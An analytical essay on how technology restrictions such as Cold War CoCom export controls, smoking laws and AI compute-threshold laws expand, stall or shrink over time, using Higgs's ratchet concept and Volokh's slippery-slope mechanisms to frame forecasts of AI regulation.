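# How Narrow Technology Restrictions Expand, Stall or Shrink, and How to Forecast AI Regulation

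## What counts as a ratchet in technology restrictions

A technology restriction is a binding rule that limits who may make, sell, export or use a technology. Governments have restricted weapons, encryption software, fast computers, biological research and, more recently, advanced chips and artificial intelligence. The first restriction on a technology is usually narrow, covering a few products or buyers. Some then grow for decades, while others stay the same or disappear. People who expect growth often speak of a "ratchet", after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. Writers use the word loosely, but forecasting whether AI rules will grow requires a stricter definition.

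### Export controls and domestic safety rules

Much of the evidence comes from export controls, a state's limits on the goods and know-how that may leave its territory. States use them mostly to keep things of military value from rivals, though many of those things are dual-use, meaning they also have civilian uses. Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, divides every export control system into a list, a licensing process and a means of making companies comply. The three parts rest, respectively, on the assumptions that officials can define the goods, know whom to keep them from and can control their transfer.

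*Steps for Using the EAR*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide to the US Export Administration Regulations, lists five facts for an exporter to establish: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The exporter first looks for the item on the control list, the official list of goods and technologies that need permission for export. The item's entry gives a reason for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter then looks up the destination in a chart of countries. An X where the country meets that reason means that the sale needs a government export licence unless an exception applies. Even without an X, a forbidden end user or end use can block the sale, including the sale of a product that is not on the control list.

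Matching a product to the list takes judgment. Evans points out that the EU list has an entry for cameras with a certain kind of detector that responds to wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres, but none for "infrared cameras". Such exact wording lets exporters know which products are covered, but officials must keep rewriting it as products change.

A domestic safety rule governs what people do inside the jurisdiction, whoever the customer is. California's SB 53 of September 2025, for example, applies to general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOPs), a measure of the size of a training run. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes later fine-tuning. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, developers must publish their safety frameworks and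 transparency reports, and the law also sets up incident reporting and extends whistleblower protection. The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a company that fails to comply (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Unlike a licensing rule, these provisions don't require permission in advance. Some domestic rules do, such as those for new medicines, and a disclosure law that became an approval law would have expanded a great deal even if it covered the same companies.

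### Higgs's definition

The strict sense of "ratchet" comes from the economist Robert Higgs's work on the growth of the US government. Higgs (1985), in *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change*, divided an episode into five stages: normal growth, sudden expansion in a crisis, a plateau, retrenchment, and normal growth again. The account became a chapter of his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. For an episode to count as a ratchet, government must shrink after the crisis but remain larger than it would have been had the crisis never happened. If it later returns to the path it would have followed without the crisis, the expansion was temporary and does not count.

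Higgs was also concerned with growth in a government's authority rather than its size. Hiring more soldiers at market wages makes a government larger, but drafting them gives it a new kind of authority over people's lives. Technology restrictions count as growth in authority because they can extend it very far at little cost to the treasury.

For technology rules, a ratchet can be defined more simply as a tightening that later loosening does not fully reverse. Several other patterns resemble this.

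Steady growth is the most troublesome of them, because when a trend is rising, almost any later level is higher than almost any earlier one. *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?* (Holcombe 1993) examines US federal spending since 1800 and finds apparent ratchets around the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. After allowing for war-related spending and for each year's dependence on the last, the paper clearly identifies only the First World War and Depression ratchets, both of which coincided with a change in the underlying growth trend.

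A single large step also differs from a ratchet. Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman (1961) described British public spending as a series of plateaus separated by wartime peaks, with each war raising the tolerable level of tax. Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure*, treat this pattern and the ratchet as variants of one idea because the data look much the same. The difference is often visible in technology rules. For example, a government that adds forty products to a list in one year and never changes the list again has taken a single step without retreating.

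A rule can also last because nobody repeals it. Econlib's *Government Growth* cites New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War, as a legacy of wartime power. A rule's survival alone shows only persistence. The rule is part of a ratchet when the government withdrew some of its wartime controls and kept others.

The evidence on government spending is fairly discouraging for the ratchet theory. Durevall and Henrekson tested two centuries of Swedish and British data and found some signs of lopsided adjustment, chiefly in Britain after 1948, but concluded that the ratchet is not a general cause of government growth. Higgs had answered this kind of criticism in 2008, in the History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, by arguing that spending is only one facet of government and that no tidy data series exists for the scope of its power. That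 is a fair reply, but a claim about scope can't be refuted if scope can't be measured, so anyone who applies the idea to technology rules has to say what scope consists of.

### The dimensions on which a rule can grow

Scope has at least six dimensions: the items a rule covers, the threshold above which it applies, the destinations, the actors it binds, the duties it imposes, and the effort that goes into enforcement. (Enforcement is not strictly part of a rule's text, but a rule without inspectors is a different rule in practice.)

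Expansion in the items covered has the longest history. The 1909 Declaration of London sorted the goods that a navy might seize in wartime into absolute contraband, conditional contraband and a free list. States could move goods to a stricter list on their own authority, and by the end of the First World War, Evans writes, essentially all trade had become contraband. A milder form of this asymmetry remains today, since states that build national lists from internationally agreed ones may add items but not remove them.

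A restriction can also expand to cover more actors, which is harder to spot because the list of goods can stay the same. The US regulations apply to some foreign-made products if they contain enough controlled American content or come directly from American technology. *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (John Krige and Mario Daniels, *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2023) notes that the Biden administration's chip controls also apply to American citizens and permanent residents who work for semiconductor firms in China, so the restriction covers people and what they know.

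These dimensions can move in different directions. Suppose a country restricts exports of industrial lasers, tightens the rule after a crisis in year 4, and relaxes parts of it by year 8.

| Dimension | Year 1 | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 8 against year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Lasers | Lasers and spare parts | Lasers and spare parts | Tighter |
| Threshold | 10 kilowatts | 5 kilowatts | 20 kilowatts | Looser |
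| Destinations | 2 countries | 12 countries | 9 countries | Tighter |
| Actors | Domestic makers | Makers and foreign resellers | Makers and foreign resellers | Tighter |
| Duties | Licence | Licence and yearly report | Licence | Same |
| Enforcement | 40 inspectors | 100 inspectors | 30 inspectors | Looser |

Whether the rule is stricter in year 8 than in year 1 depends on the firm. A firm that sells 15-kilowatt lasers to one of the two original countries no longer needs a licence, but a firm that sells 25-kilowatt lasers to one of the seven added countries now needs one. Any overall verdict depends on how much weight one gives each row, and people could reasonably disagree about that, so it is usually better to say which dimension became stricter or looser.

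### When the text stays still and the technology moves

Nominal stringency is how strict a rule is as written, and effective stringency is how much activity it stops or burdens in practice. The two can diverge even if no one amends the rule, especially when it contains a number. American limits on supercomputer exports had this problem in the 1990s, and AI laws have it now.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reports that, as of July 2024, one model on the EU market had officially crossed that threshold and estimates put a few others above it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, later counted 33 publicly disclosed models above it through about mid-2025. Part of the increase is probably due to better counting, since the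 33 include models that were already out in July 2024, such as GPT-4 Turbo. Many of the estimates are also rough, but the number is clearly rising. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites growth in average training compute of four to five times a year. At that pace, a developer whose models now use a tenth of a fixed threshold will cross it in about a year and a half.

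Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, the threshold in California's law. A given law could bind more or fewer models than these counts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of about 30 notable models above 10^26 at the start of 2027 and more than 200 at the start of 2030. A legislature can avoid this growth by tying the threshold to the frontier. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

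A fixed compute threshold that silently tightens can also loosen. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP today. At the slowest of those rates, it would take about 7 × 10^25 FLOP a year later, and a developer could reach it while staying below California's threshold. The threshold would then burden more companies every year while preventing less of the original danger. Whether that counts as tightening depends on whether we measure the burden on companies or the protection from danger.

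### Measuring how much remains

The retained fraction expresses how much of a rise in restriction survives:

retained fraction = (later level − starting level) ÷ (peak level − starting level)

In the laser example, if 10% of exports needed a licence in year 1, 60% at the peak and 35% in year 8, the retained fraction is (35 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10) = 0.5, so half of the rise remains. The same formula gives (9 − 2) ÷ (12 − 2) = 0.7 for destinations and −2 for the threshold, which is negative because the limit ended up looser than it began. The formula also ignores trends. If the share of exports needing a licence would have risen to 20% by year 8 without a crisis, only 15 of the 25 extra percentage points pass Higgs's test.

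A first restriction can have five outcomes. In the table, the starting level is the level that the first restriction set.

| Outcome | State of the rule at the date of observation | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | Reaches further than the first version, at or near its peak | About 1 |
| Partial retreat | Grew, then loosened, but still reaches further than the first version | Between 0 and 1 |
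| Stall | Remains about where the first version put it | Undefined, since nothing rose |
| Lapse | Ended on its expiry date, or because nobody renewed it | Below 0, or undefined if the rule never grew |
| Reversal | A government decision cut it back to the first version or below, or repealed it | 0 or below, or undefined if the rule never grew |

Only partial retreat is a ratchet in the strict sense. An expansion may also prove to be one, but we can't tell until somebody tries to loosen the rule. A law with a frozen threshold is hard to classify because it is a stall on paper but may be an expansion in practice. Anyone counting outcomes therefore has to state whether they are using nominal or effective stringency.

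### Why the year of observation matters

The outcome recorded for a restriction also depends on when it is judged. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) traces American controls from the Export Control Act of 1949, which Congress regarded as temporary. Congress renewed the act seven times up to 1965, and in 1962 widened it to cover exports that might add to a hostile country's economic strength as well as its military strength. Someone judging in 1965 would have recorded an expansion. In 1969 Congress replaced the act with one meant to balance security against trade, and recommended for the first time that officials consider whether buyers could get a comparable product from a country that did not restrict it ("foreign availability"). Someone judging in the mid-1970s might well have recorded a partial retreat, at least in the law's aims. After the Soviet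 invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter denied all pending and future licences for technology exports to the Soviet Union. In 1994 the Western allies disbanded CoCom, the committee through which they had coordinated their embargo lists.

Those judges would have reached different answers because they looked at the same history at different times, not because they were careless. A researcher who picks the year after seeing that history can get nearly any answer. The remedy is to fix the interval beforehand, say five and ten years after the first restriction, and to treat younger rules as unfinished cases. California's law took effect in January 2026, so its first assessment would come in 2031.

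## How a first restriction changes the politics of the next

The fact that a government passed a narrow restriction before a broader one doesn't show that the first led to the second. A growing threat may have produced both, and the broader rule might have come just as soon without the narrow one. Congress widened the Export Control Act in 1962, perhaps partly because of the 1949 act, or perhaps entirely because of the Cold War.

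### Cause or common cause

In the law review article *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) says a person faces a slippery slope when a decision they find appealing materially raises the chance that others will later make a decision they oppose. This can happen even when the two decisions are easy to tell apart in principle, because the risk depends on where other voters, judges and legislators will draw the line. The later decision does not have to become probable. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, which treats slippery slopes as chains of arguments, also requires only that one step make the next more likely.

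Without the reference to what anyone opposes, the definition gives a test for technology rules:

effect of the first restriction = P(broader restriction, given the first) − P(broader restriction, without the first)

Both probabilities refer to the same government facing the same threat, so nobody can observe both. Comparing governments that passed a first restriction with governments that didn't is a poor substitute. Suppose half of all countries face a serious threat and half a mild one. Of the seriously threatened countries, 80% pass a narrow restriction and 50% pass a broad one, and neither choice influences the other. In the mildly threatened countries, the figures are 20% and 10%. Then 42% of countries with a narrow restriction also pass a broad one, compared with 18% of those without. The narrow restriction appears to more than double the chance of a broad one, but the difference comes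 entirely from how serious the threat is.

Better evidence would come from comparing governments that faced the same threat, where some passed the first rule and others lost it by a few votes or to a veto. Timing also helps. When a broader rule follows a new attack or accident, that event could explain it, but a broader rule that arrives while the threat is receding is harder to explain without the earlier rule. If the first rule helped the second pass, the second should rely on registers, staff or legal powers created by the first, or win votes from people who had earlier refused to go so far.

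Gun control is a case where these clues can conflict. Volokh notes that confiscation eventually followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but concedes that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it. The British and Australian measures of the late 1990s came soon after mass shootings at Dunblane and Port Arthur, and the shootings explain the timing far better than the registers do. The registers may still have made confiscation more practical.

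*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) contrasts Ronald Reagan's failure to restructure public pensions with Margaret Thatcher's success. American workers' contributions paid for the previous generation's retirement, so a move to private accounts would have made one generation pay twice, for its parents and for itself. Britain had never built up a mature earnings-related scheme, so its double-payment problem was far smaller. The two leaders had similar aims, and the policies they inherited plausibly determined how much loosening was possible, though the countries also differ in how easily a leader can pass a law.

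### Volokh's five mechanisms

**Lowered costs.** A first measure can make a second one cheaper without changing anybody's mind. Volokh imagines a city considering street cameras, which it could later connect to face-recognition software and a permanent archive. Some voters like the idea but not the price, and a proposal needs about 55% of the vote to pass.

| Share of voters | View | Plain cameras | Cameras with face recognition, from scratch | Face recognition, once cameras are up |
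|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Want no cameras | No | No | No |
| 14% | Want plain cameras and accept the cost | Yes | No | No |
| 6% | Would like plain cameras but not at this cost | No | No | No |
| 42% | Want face recognition and accept the cost | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 18% | Would like face recognition but not at this cost | No | No | Yes |
| Total in favour | | 56% | 42% | 60% |

Face recognition fails if the city proposes it at the outset but passes once the cameras are up. A later proposal to remove everything also fails, because removal would no longer save the 18% the purchase price. The voters who wanted only plain cameras supplied the winning margin for the result they like least.

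In AI, a duty to report large training runs would similarly lower the cost of a licensing system, since officials would already know whom to license. Besides information, Volokh suggests asking what tools, experience and legal powers a measure would give the government, and what else those would make easier.

Enforcement can produce the same pattern. Some people think a ban is slightly unwise but dislike seeing people openly break the law even more. If a town bans drones near its airport and pilots ignore the ban, these people may vote to make drone registration compulsory, even though they would have preferred no ban.

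**Changed attitudes.** Few people have time to study technical policy, so many treat the law as evidence about the world. If Congress banned a substance, they assume it is probably dangerous. They can also infer a broader principle than the legislature intended. Someone who accepts red-light cameras may conclude that the government is entitled to photograph drivers who break the law, or even to record anyone in a public place. Volokh conjectures that the effect is strongest where the public has weak opinions, trusts the legal system and regards the subject as one for experts. AI fits the last condition well and the other two less clearly.

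Voters and journalists pay little attention to minor amendments, and even less to the sixth or seventh in a series. An export agency that adds one component at a time to its control list will probably meet less resistance than one that adds forty at once. Inattention helps whichever side has the support of trusted institutions or cares most about the outcome, whether that side wants more restriction or less, so an industry lobby can use it to win one quiet exemption after another.

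**Shifts in political power.** A law can change the size of the groups that support or oppose the next law. In another of Volokh's examples, gun owners make up half the electorate and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while non-owners favour it by 75% to 25%. The ban loses, 47.5% to 52.5%. The legislature then makes handguns harder to buy, and over the years ownership falls to 40%. The ban now wins, 53% to 47%, even though opinion within each group is still split as before. Similarly, an AI rule that discouraged small developers from entering the market would leave fewer of them to lobby against a stricter rule.

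A first restriction can create momentum for the next because legislators don't know exactly how much a vote will hurt them politically, so they use recent results to estimate it. After the US House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, its supporters declared that the National Rifle Association had lost its hold on Congress. Nervous legislators could lower their estimate of the Association's strength even if that strength hadn't changed. Momentum can also favour repeal. According to a history of Prohibition that Volokh cites, New York's repeal of its state law in 1923 gave opponents of the national ban a great psychological lift.

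None of these mechanisms operates automatically. If 30% of voters want no rule, 40% a moderate rule and 30% a severe one, and both outer groups prefer the moderate rule to the opposite extreme, the moderates can get their way. They can pass the moderate rule with the group that wants a severe one, then block any tightening with the group that wants no rule. Slippage requires something to change, such as falling costs or shifting opinions. Volokh argues more from hypothetical votes than from measured ones, and says the analysis "cries out for empirical research".

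### What agencies and firms do after the law passes

Political scientists call much the same process "policy feedback", the influence of existing policies on later politics. E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics", and Pierson reviews later attempts to explain how they do.

One way a policy affects later ones is by giving the agency that runs it staff, data and practice. These make some later policies feasible and leave others out of reach. Pierson cites G. John Ikenberry's account of the 1970s energy crisis, in which earlier policies had left the US government without the expertise to intervene extensively in energy exploration and development. Pierson expects a policy to build specialised skills mainly when it requires intrusive and complex oversight. A licensing system, whose officials must judge individual exports, fits that description better than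 a law that requires companies to publish documents.

A policy also becomes harder to reverse when people and firms invest on the assumption that it will last, because abandoning it would waste what they spent. Pierson borrows the economic idea of "lock-in", which explains why an established technology can persist despite better alternatives. High set-up costs, learning through use, the benefits of doing what others do, and the expectation that others will keep doing it all favour the option already in place. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik applied similar reasoning to reforms that had passed against the odds. Airline deregulation lasted partly because it remade the industry that might have fought to reverse it. By contrast, Congress simplified the tax code in 1986 but later filled it with new exceptions.

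Once a company has hired compliance staff and built a reporting system, it has less to gain from repealing the law than it had from defeating it. It may even want the law extended to rivals that haven't borne the expense. This depends on where the rivals are. A domestic safety rule can bind every company that sells in the country, so an established firm may reasonably ask for wider coverage. An export control leaves foreign competitors free to make the sale, and a firm that has lost customers to them is more likely to ask for the rule to be loosened. If so, business pressure should expand domestic rules more often than it expands export controls.

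The main weakness of this research is that it collects examples without showing how typical they are. Pierson writes that "we do not know" how common feedback effects on interest groups are, but expects them to matter most where those groups are not yet well established, because a small early advantage can then reinforce itself. That condition fit AI policy better in 2023 than it does now.

### When a weak law forestalls a stronger one

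A first restriction can also make the next one less likely, most simply because it satisfies people. Public support for action often falls after the government acts, even modestly, and legislators turn to other problems.

Voluntary measures can reduce demand for regulation before any law exists. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) ran experiments for *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* in which they told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. A weak law usually covers a whole industry from the start, so it might reduce demand more than a voluntary pledge would, though the experiments didn't test that.

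The prospect of action by one government can make another less likely to act. The USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?* reports that McCann, Shipan and Volden (2015) found that national discussion of a reform made some US states less likely to pass their own. These states had less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies, and their legislators may have hoped that Congress would solve the problem for them.

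A weak law can block a stronger one more directly through preemption, in which a higher level of government displaces state or local law. It can also provoke new opposition. Pierson cites David Vogel's history of American business in the 1970s, when new regulatory statutes covered many industries at once. This made executives more aware of their common interests and led them to form or revive organisations such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. By the same logic, a rule for a handful of frontier AI developers gives most companies little reason to organise, while a rule for every business that uses AI would bring banks, hospitals and retailers into the same coalition.

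### Smoking rules in fifty states

Few tests allow for the possibility that a first restriction could make the next one either more or less likely. *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden, 2006) does so for American smoking laws. It examines whether early local restrictions made a state law more likely, which it calls a "snowball" effect, or less likely, which it calls a "pressure valve" effect. Cigarettes are very different from computer chips, but enough cities and states passed comparable smoking rules to test both possibilities.

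They followed all 50 states from 1975 to 2000 and recorded three kinds of law: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and bans on selling cigarettes outside their original packs. A state remained in the data for each kind of law until it passed one, which gave 2,256 observations. For each year, they measured the share of the state's population living in larger cities with a local rule, then estimated how that share affected the chance of a state law. They controlled for lobbying, political ideology, smoking rates, tobacco production and the laws of neighbouring states.

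On average, local rules had no detectable effect, but their effects differed between legislatures. They made a state law less likely (the pressure valve) in just over half the states, the two effects roughly balanced in about a third, and local rules made a state law more likely (the snowball) in the rest. The direction depended on how professional the legislature was, meaning whether its members had good salaries, staff and long sessions. For restaurant laws, the estimated chance of a state law in any one year was as follows:

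| Legislators' salary (in 2000 dollars) | No one covered by local rules | Half the population covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Near 0% |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

These gaps add up quickly. A 2% annual chance amounts to about 18% over ten years, and a 16% chance to more than 80%.

The effect of local laws also depended on the strength of health lobbies. Each additional percentage point of local coverage cut the odds of a state law by over 3% where health lobbies were weak and raised the odds by just over 2% where they were strongest. But when Shipan and Volden examined the three kinds of law separately, this result held only for the sales bans.

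The authors acknowledge that a common cause could distort the findings. If dislike of smoking grew across a state for reasons they didn't measure, cities and the legislature would both have acted, and the snowball effect would look stronger than it was. The same bias would tend to hide a pressure valve effect, so the negative results are more convincing than the positive ones. The study also covers cities and states, not successive laws from one legislature, but it is still a strong reason to doubt that first restrictions have any single, general tendency to expand.

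### The argument over small first steps in AI

Opponents of regulation often make the gun-register argument about AI. A reporting duty looks harmless, they say, but it gives officials a list of developers and an office to maintain it. A licence requirement is then easy to add, and officials who can refuse licences can stop development. Volokh offers two rules of thumb that support this position. One is a presumption against even small restrictions in an area one cares about, unless the benefits are large. The other is a presumption against modest proposals from groups that openly want more. If a proposal seems too modest to achieve its backers' stated goals, Volokh reasons, a victory will probably lead to broader proposals. Some AI safety advocates believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, and it's hard to imagine published safety reports satisfying them.

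It is fair to suspect that advocates of a first restriction will ask for more, but that doesn't mean they will get it. The argument is more useful when it explains how the first restriction would make the next one easier. Of six routes from gun registration to confiscation, Volokh found only two fairly plausible, and both involved making enforcement less expensive or legally easier. California's SB 53 gives officials documents and incident reports that would help them write a stricter law, but it gives them no system for approving models before release. It therefore does much less to make licensing easier than a licensing office with a short list of covered products would.

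Safety advocates who welcome a small first law are relying on the same mechanisms. They expect it to train officials, settle definitions, and show that the industry can comply and that politicians can support regulation without ending their careers. Others fear that legislators will pass something weak and consider AI safety solved, or that companies will offer to accept a weak national law if it preempts stronger state laws. They also worry about lock-in, because a law built around the wrong measure of danger could gain an agency, a compliance industry and defenders before anyone corrects it.

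These camps disagree mainly about what happens in the years after the first law passes. Shipan and Volden's results suggest that a small first step is more likely to lead to further restrictions when the legislature has the time and staff to learn from it and organised advocates keep pressing for more. A first AI law in a state with a full-time legislature and active safety groups is therefore more likely to be expanded than the same law in a state with neither.

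Refusing the small step is also risky for both sides. Volokh observes that blocking a modest measure can anger a public that wants action and make a severe measure more likely. It may be possible to reassure opponents instead, by making the feared next step harder or by giving each side something it wants. The city in Volokh's example could buy cameras that don't work with face-recognition software. An AI reporting law could forbid officials to use the reports for licensing, although a later legislature could repeal that ban.

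## Security crises and the Cold War embargo lists

The mechanisms in the previous section mostly work slowly, through budgets, habits and lobbying. A war can change a restriction within months, and Higgs's theory is about what remains of that change after the emergency. The Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc is one of the few long tests of the theory for technology restrictions. Western governments kept the embargo in place for more than forty years, through the Korean War, the détente of the 1970s, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Researchers have estimated how many items it covered at different dates.

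### How CoCom worked

The United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what none of them would sell to communist countries. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, by the Office of Technology Assessment (1979), a research agency of the US Congress, traces CoCom's first thirty years. The founders, led by American, British and French officials, finished designing CoCom in November 1949. It began work in January 1950 with seven members, and eight more, including West Germany and Japan, joined by 1953. The members signed no treaty and probably wrote no founding agreement, partly because some governments doubted that a peacetime embargo was legal and did not want to defend one at home. Their diplomats met secretly in Paris and had no power to punish a member that broke the rules.

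Every decision had to be unanimous. The members maintained three lists: one of munitions, one of nuclear materials and equipment, and an industrial list of dual-use goods such as jet engines and computers. Hardly anyone objected to banning weapons sales, so the arguments were about the industrial list. Its strictest part named goods that no member would sell without everyone's permission. For other goods, members accepted quotas or promised to track how buyers used them. Every few years they reviewed the lists and proposed additions, deletions and new technical descriptions.

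Because changes required unanimous agreement, existing rules tended to stay in place. According to State Department records, the members added five items to the embargo and removed five in a late 1959 review, but deadlocked over five kinds of electronic equipment. Most members wanted to allow sales of three of them for non-strategic uses. The Americans refused, but were willing to relax the definitions of the other two, which mattered most to Britain. France wouldn't accept that concession without a settlement on the first three, so all five stayed under embargo.

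The same rule could stop a restriction from growing. In 1962 the United States wanted its allies to stop selling large steel pipe for an oil pipeline from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. Washington took the proposal to NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Washington couldn't stop Britain, Italy or Japan from selling similar pipe. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only about a year.

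Large changes therefore needed something that could persuade all the members at once, such as a common threat or, at first, American money. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe came to $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe, but by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The Battle Act of 1951 provided for cutting off aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods, though no administration ever did so.

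### Item counts from 1949 to 1990

CoCom did not publish its lists, so Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated the length of the embargo list from published national lists and private interviews. The Office of Technology Assessment printed their figures up to 1976, and *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (Raanan 1991) gives later figures. The retained fractions in the table use November 1949 as the starting level and January 1952 as the peak.

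| Date | Items under embargo | Change since previous count | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | | |
| November 1951 | 270 | +184 | |
| January 1952 | 285 | +15 | 1.00 |
| March 1954 | 265 | −20 | 0.90 |
| August 1954 | 170 | −95 | 0.42 |
| March 1958 | 181 | +11 | 0.48 |
| July 1958 | 118 | −63 | 0.16 |
| August 1965 | 161 | +43 | 0.38 |
| September 1969 | 156 | −5 | 0.35 |
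| September 1972 | 151 | −5 | 0.33 |
| March 1976 | 149 | −2 | 0.32 |
| 1985 | 124 | −25 | 0.19 |
| Early June 1990 | 116 | −8 | 0.15 |
| After the June 1990 cut | 86 | −30 | 0.00 |

The table omits the 1979 report's entry for June 1964, which appears as "1507" in the digitised text. This is almost certainly a scanning error for "150?", an uncertain count of 150. If 1507 were correct, the list would have grown more than tenfold after 1958 and then lost about nine-tenths of its items by August 1965.

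The Korean War began in June 1950, and by January 1952 the CoCom list had more than tripled, from 86 items to 285. By August 1954, a year after the armistice, CoCom had reversed well over half of the increase. The fraction of the increase that remained was (118 − 86) ÷ (285 − 86) = 0.16 in July 1958 and (149 − 86) ÷ (285 − 86) = 0.32 in March 1976. Measured at fixed intervals, it was 0.42 after five years and 0.17 after ten, the latter based on the roughly 120 items that CoCom controlled in late 1959. The outcome on all these dates was a partial retreat, which makes this a weak ratchet.

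Between November 1949 and March 1976, the number of listed items rose four times and fell six times. Including the doubtful 1964 figure would add a fifth rise. The sizes of these changes are more informative than how many there were, which depends on when the items were counted. The two wartime rises added 199 items in a little over two years, while the six falls together removed 190 items in 24 years.

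The starting level is uncertain, though, because CoCom had not begun work in November 1949. Some of the growth to 270 items probably came from a new organisation finishing its list, which would have happened without a war. If the list would have settled at 120 items in peacetime, there was no ratchet, because it had fallen to 118 by July 1958.

The retained fraction doubled between 1958 and 1976. That increase can't be a legacy of Korea either, because a legacy would have held steady or shrunk. Raanan notes that in the 1960s CoCom agreed to American proposals to cover integrated circuits and computers, while the United States agreed to free many items that the Soviet Union already had. Engineers built the first integrated circuits only in 1958. New technology was adding to the list, and Higgs's test would subtract that growth.

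Falling tension explains only some of the retreat. CoCom made its 1958 cut less than two years after Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising and within a year of the launch of Sputnik. Time's *Cutting the List* attributes the cut to pressure from allies who wanted the markets and doubted that the embargo had slowed Soviet industry. After five months of argument, the members lifted the embargo on civil aircraft, all kinds of trucks, industrial diamonds, oil-refining equipment, turbines and diesel engines. This fits the expectation that companies push to loosen export controls when foreign competitors can make the sale.

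The 1954 deal shortened the embargo list in exchange for controls that would make the embargo harder to evade. In July, the British trade minister Peter Thorneycroft told the House of Commons that the embargo list would fall from about 250 items to 170, and the quota list from 90 to 20 (Hansard 1954). Members would keep a further 60 items under watch. In the same deal, governments that had let embargoed goods pass freely through their territory agreed to control transit, and Britain agreed to control its merchants' deals with the Soviet bloc. A State Department telegram from that month shows British and American negotiators discussing removals ("peel-off"), additions ("peel-on") and improved enforcement as one package.

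### What the counts leave out

A member of parliament asked Thorneycroft whether removing a third of the items would free a third of the trade by value. Thorneycroft replied that the two were difficult to compare, partly because the negotiators had also redefined some of the items that stayed. His figure of about 250 is 15 below the table's estimate for March 1954, so the counts are approximate.

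A single entry could cover many products, so the number of entries removed could understate the effect on trade. Raanan cites a press estimate that the list covered 130,000 to 140,000 products before the 1990 reforms, or more than a thousand per entry. Members removed about a quarter of the entries in June 1990, but the US secretary of state, James Baker, expected the changes to affect about 80% of the exports under CoCom control.

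Reviews also changed the wording of entries more often than the number of entries. In 1978 the US administration said that most of the changes were updates to technical descriptions. Raising a performance limit can free most of the trade under an entry without deleting the entry, and the United States later loosened its computer controls mainly by raising such limits.

The table also covers only the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. In 1952 the allies set up a separate China Committee, ChinCom, to run a tougher embargo on China and North Korea. The CIA's *List of Export Control Lists (U.S., U.K. and International)* describes the Chinese list as including CoCom's embargo and quota lists, most of its watch list and 35 additional categories. People called the gap between the two embargoes the "China differential". It widened in August 1954, when the allies cut the Soviet list but left the Chinese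 one unchanged.

Britain abandoned the differential in May 1957. According to Hansard (1957), the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the Commons that Britain would use the same lists for China as for the Soviet bloc, and expected most other members to follow. The committee was informal and could not force a determined member to comply. The differential ended that year, although the United States kept its own ban. By 1990 China was getting better terms than the Soviet Union. A government that approved a sale to China of goods on the "Green Line" only had to notify the other CoCom members.

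### Loosening by exception

CoCom could also loosen the embargo one sale at a time. A government that wanted to let a company sell an embargoed product asked the other members for an exception, which they considered at a weekly meeting. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $62 million in 1970, $119 million in 1974 and $214 million in 1977. The 1977 figure was about nineteen times the 1967 one, or roughly eleven times after inflation. Over nearly the same period, the embargo list shrank only from 161 items to 149, so the length of the list gave little sign of this loosening.

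The exceptions were still small in value. Raanan compares the $590 million of exceptions from 1971 to 1975 with $86 billion of total exports from CoCom countries to the embargoed ones, which makes them about 0.7% of the trade. But most of that trade was in goods that CoCom didn't embargo, so it never needed an exception. The share of would-be sales of embargoed goods that went ahead would be better evidence, but nobody has that figure.

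CoCom members refused only 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. These rates make CoCom look more lenient than it was, because governments often didn't submit requests they expected to be refused. Some also avoided the committee by settling a sale privately at a high level, as Britain did when it proposed to sell Harrier jets to China.

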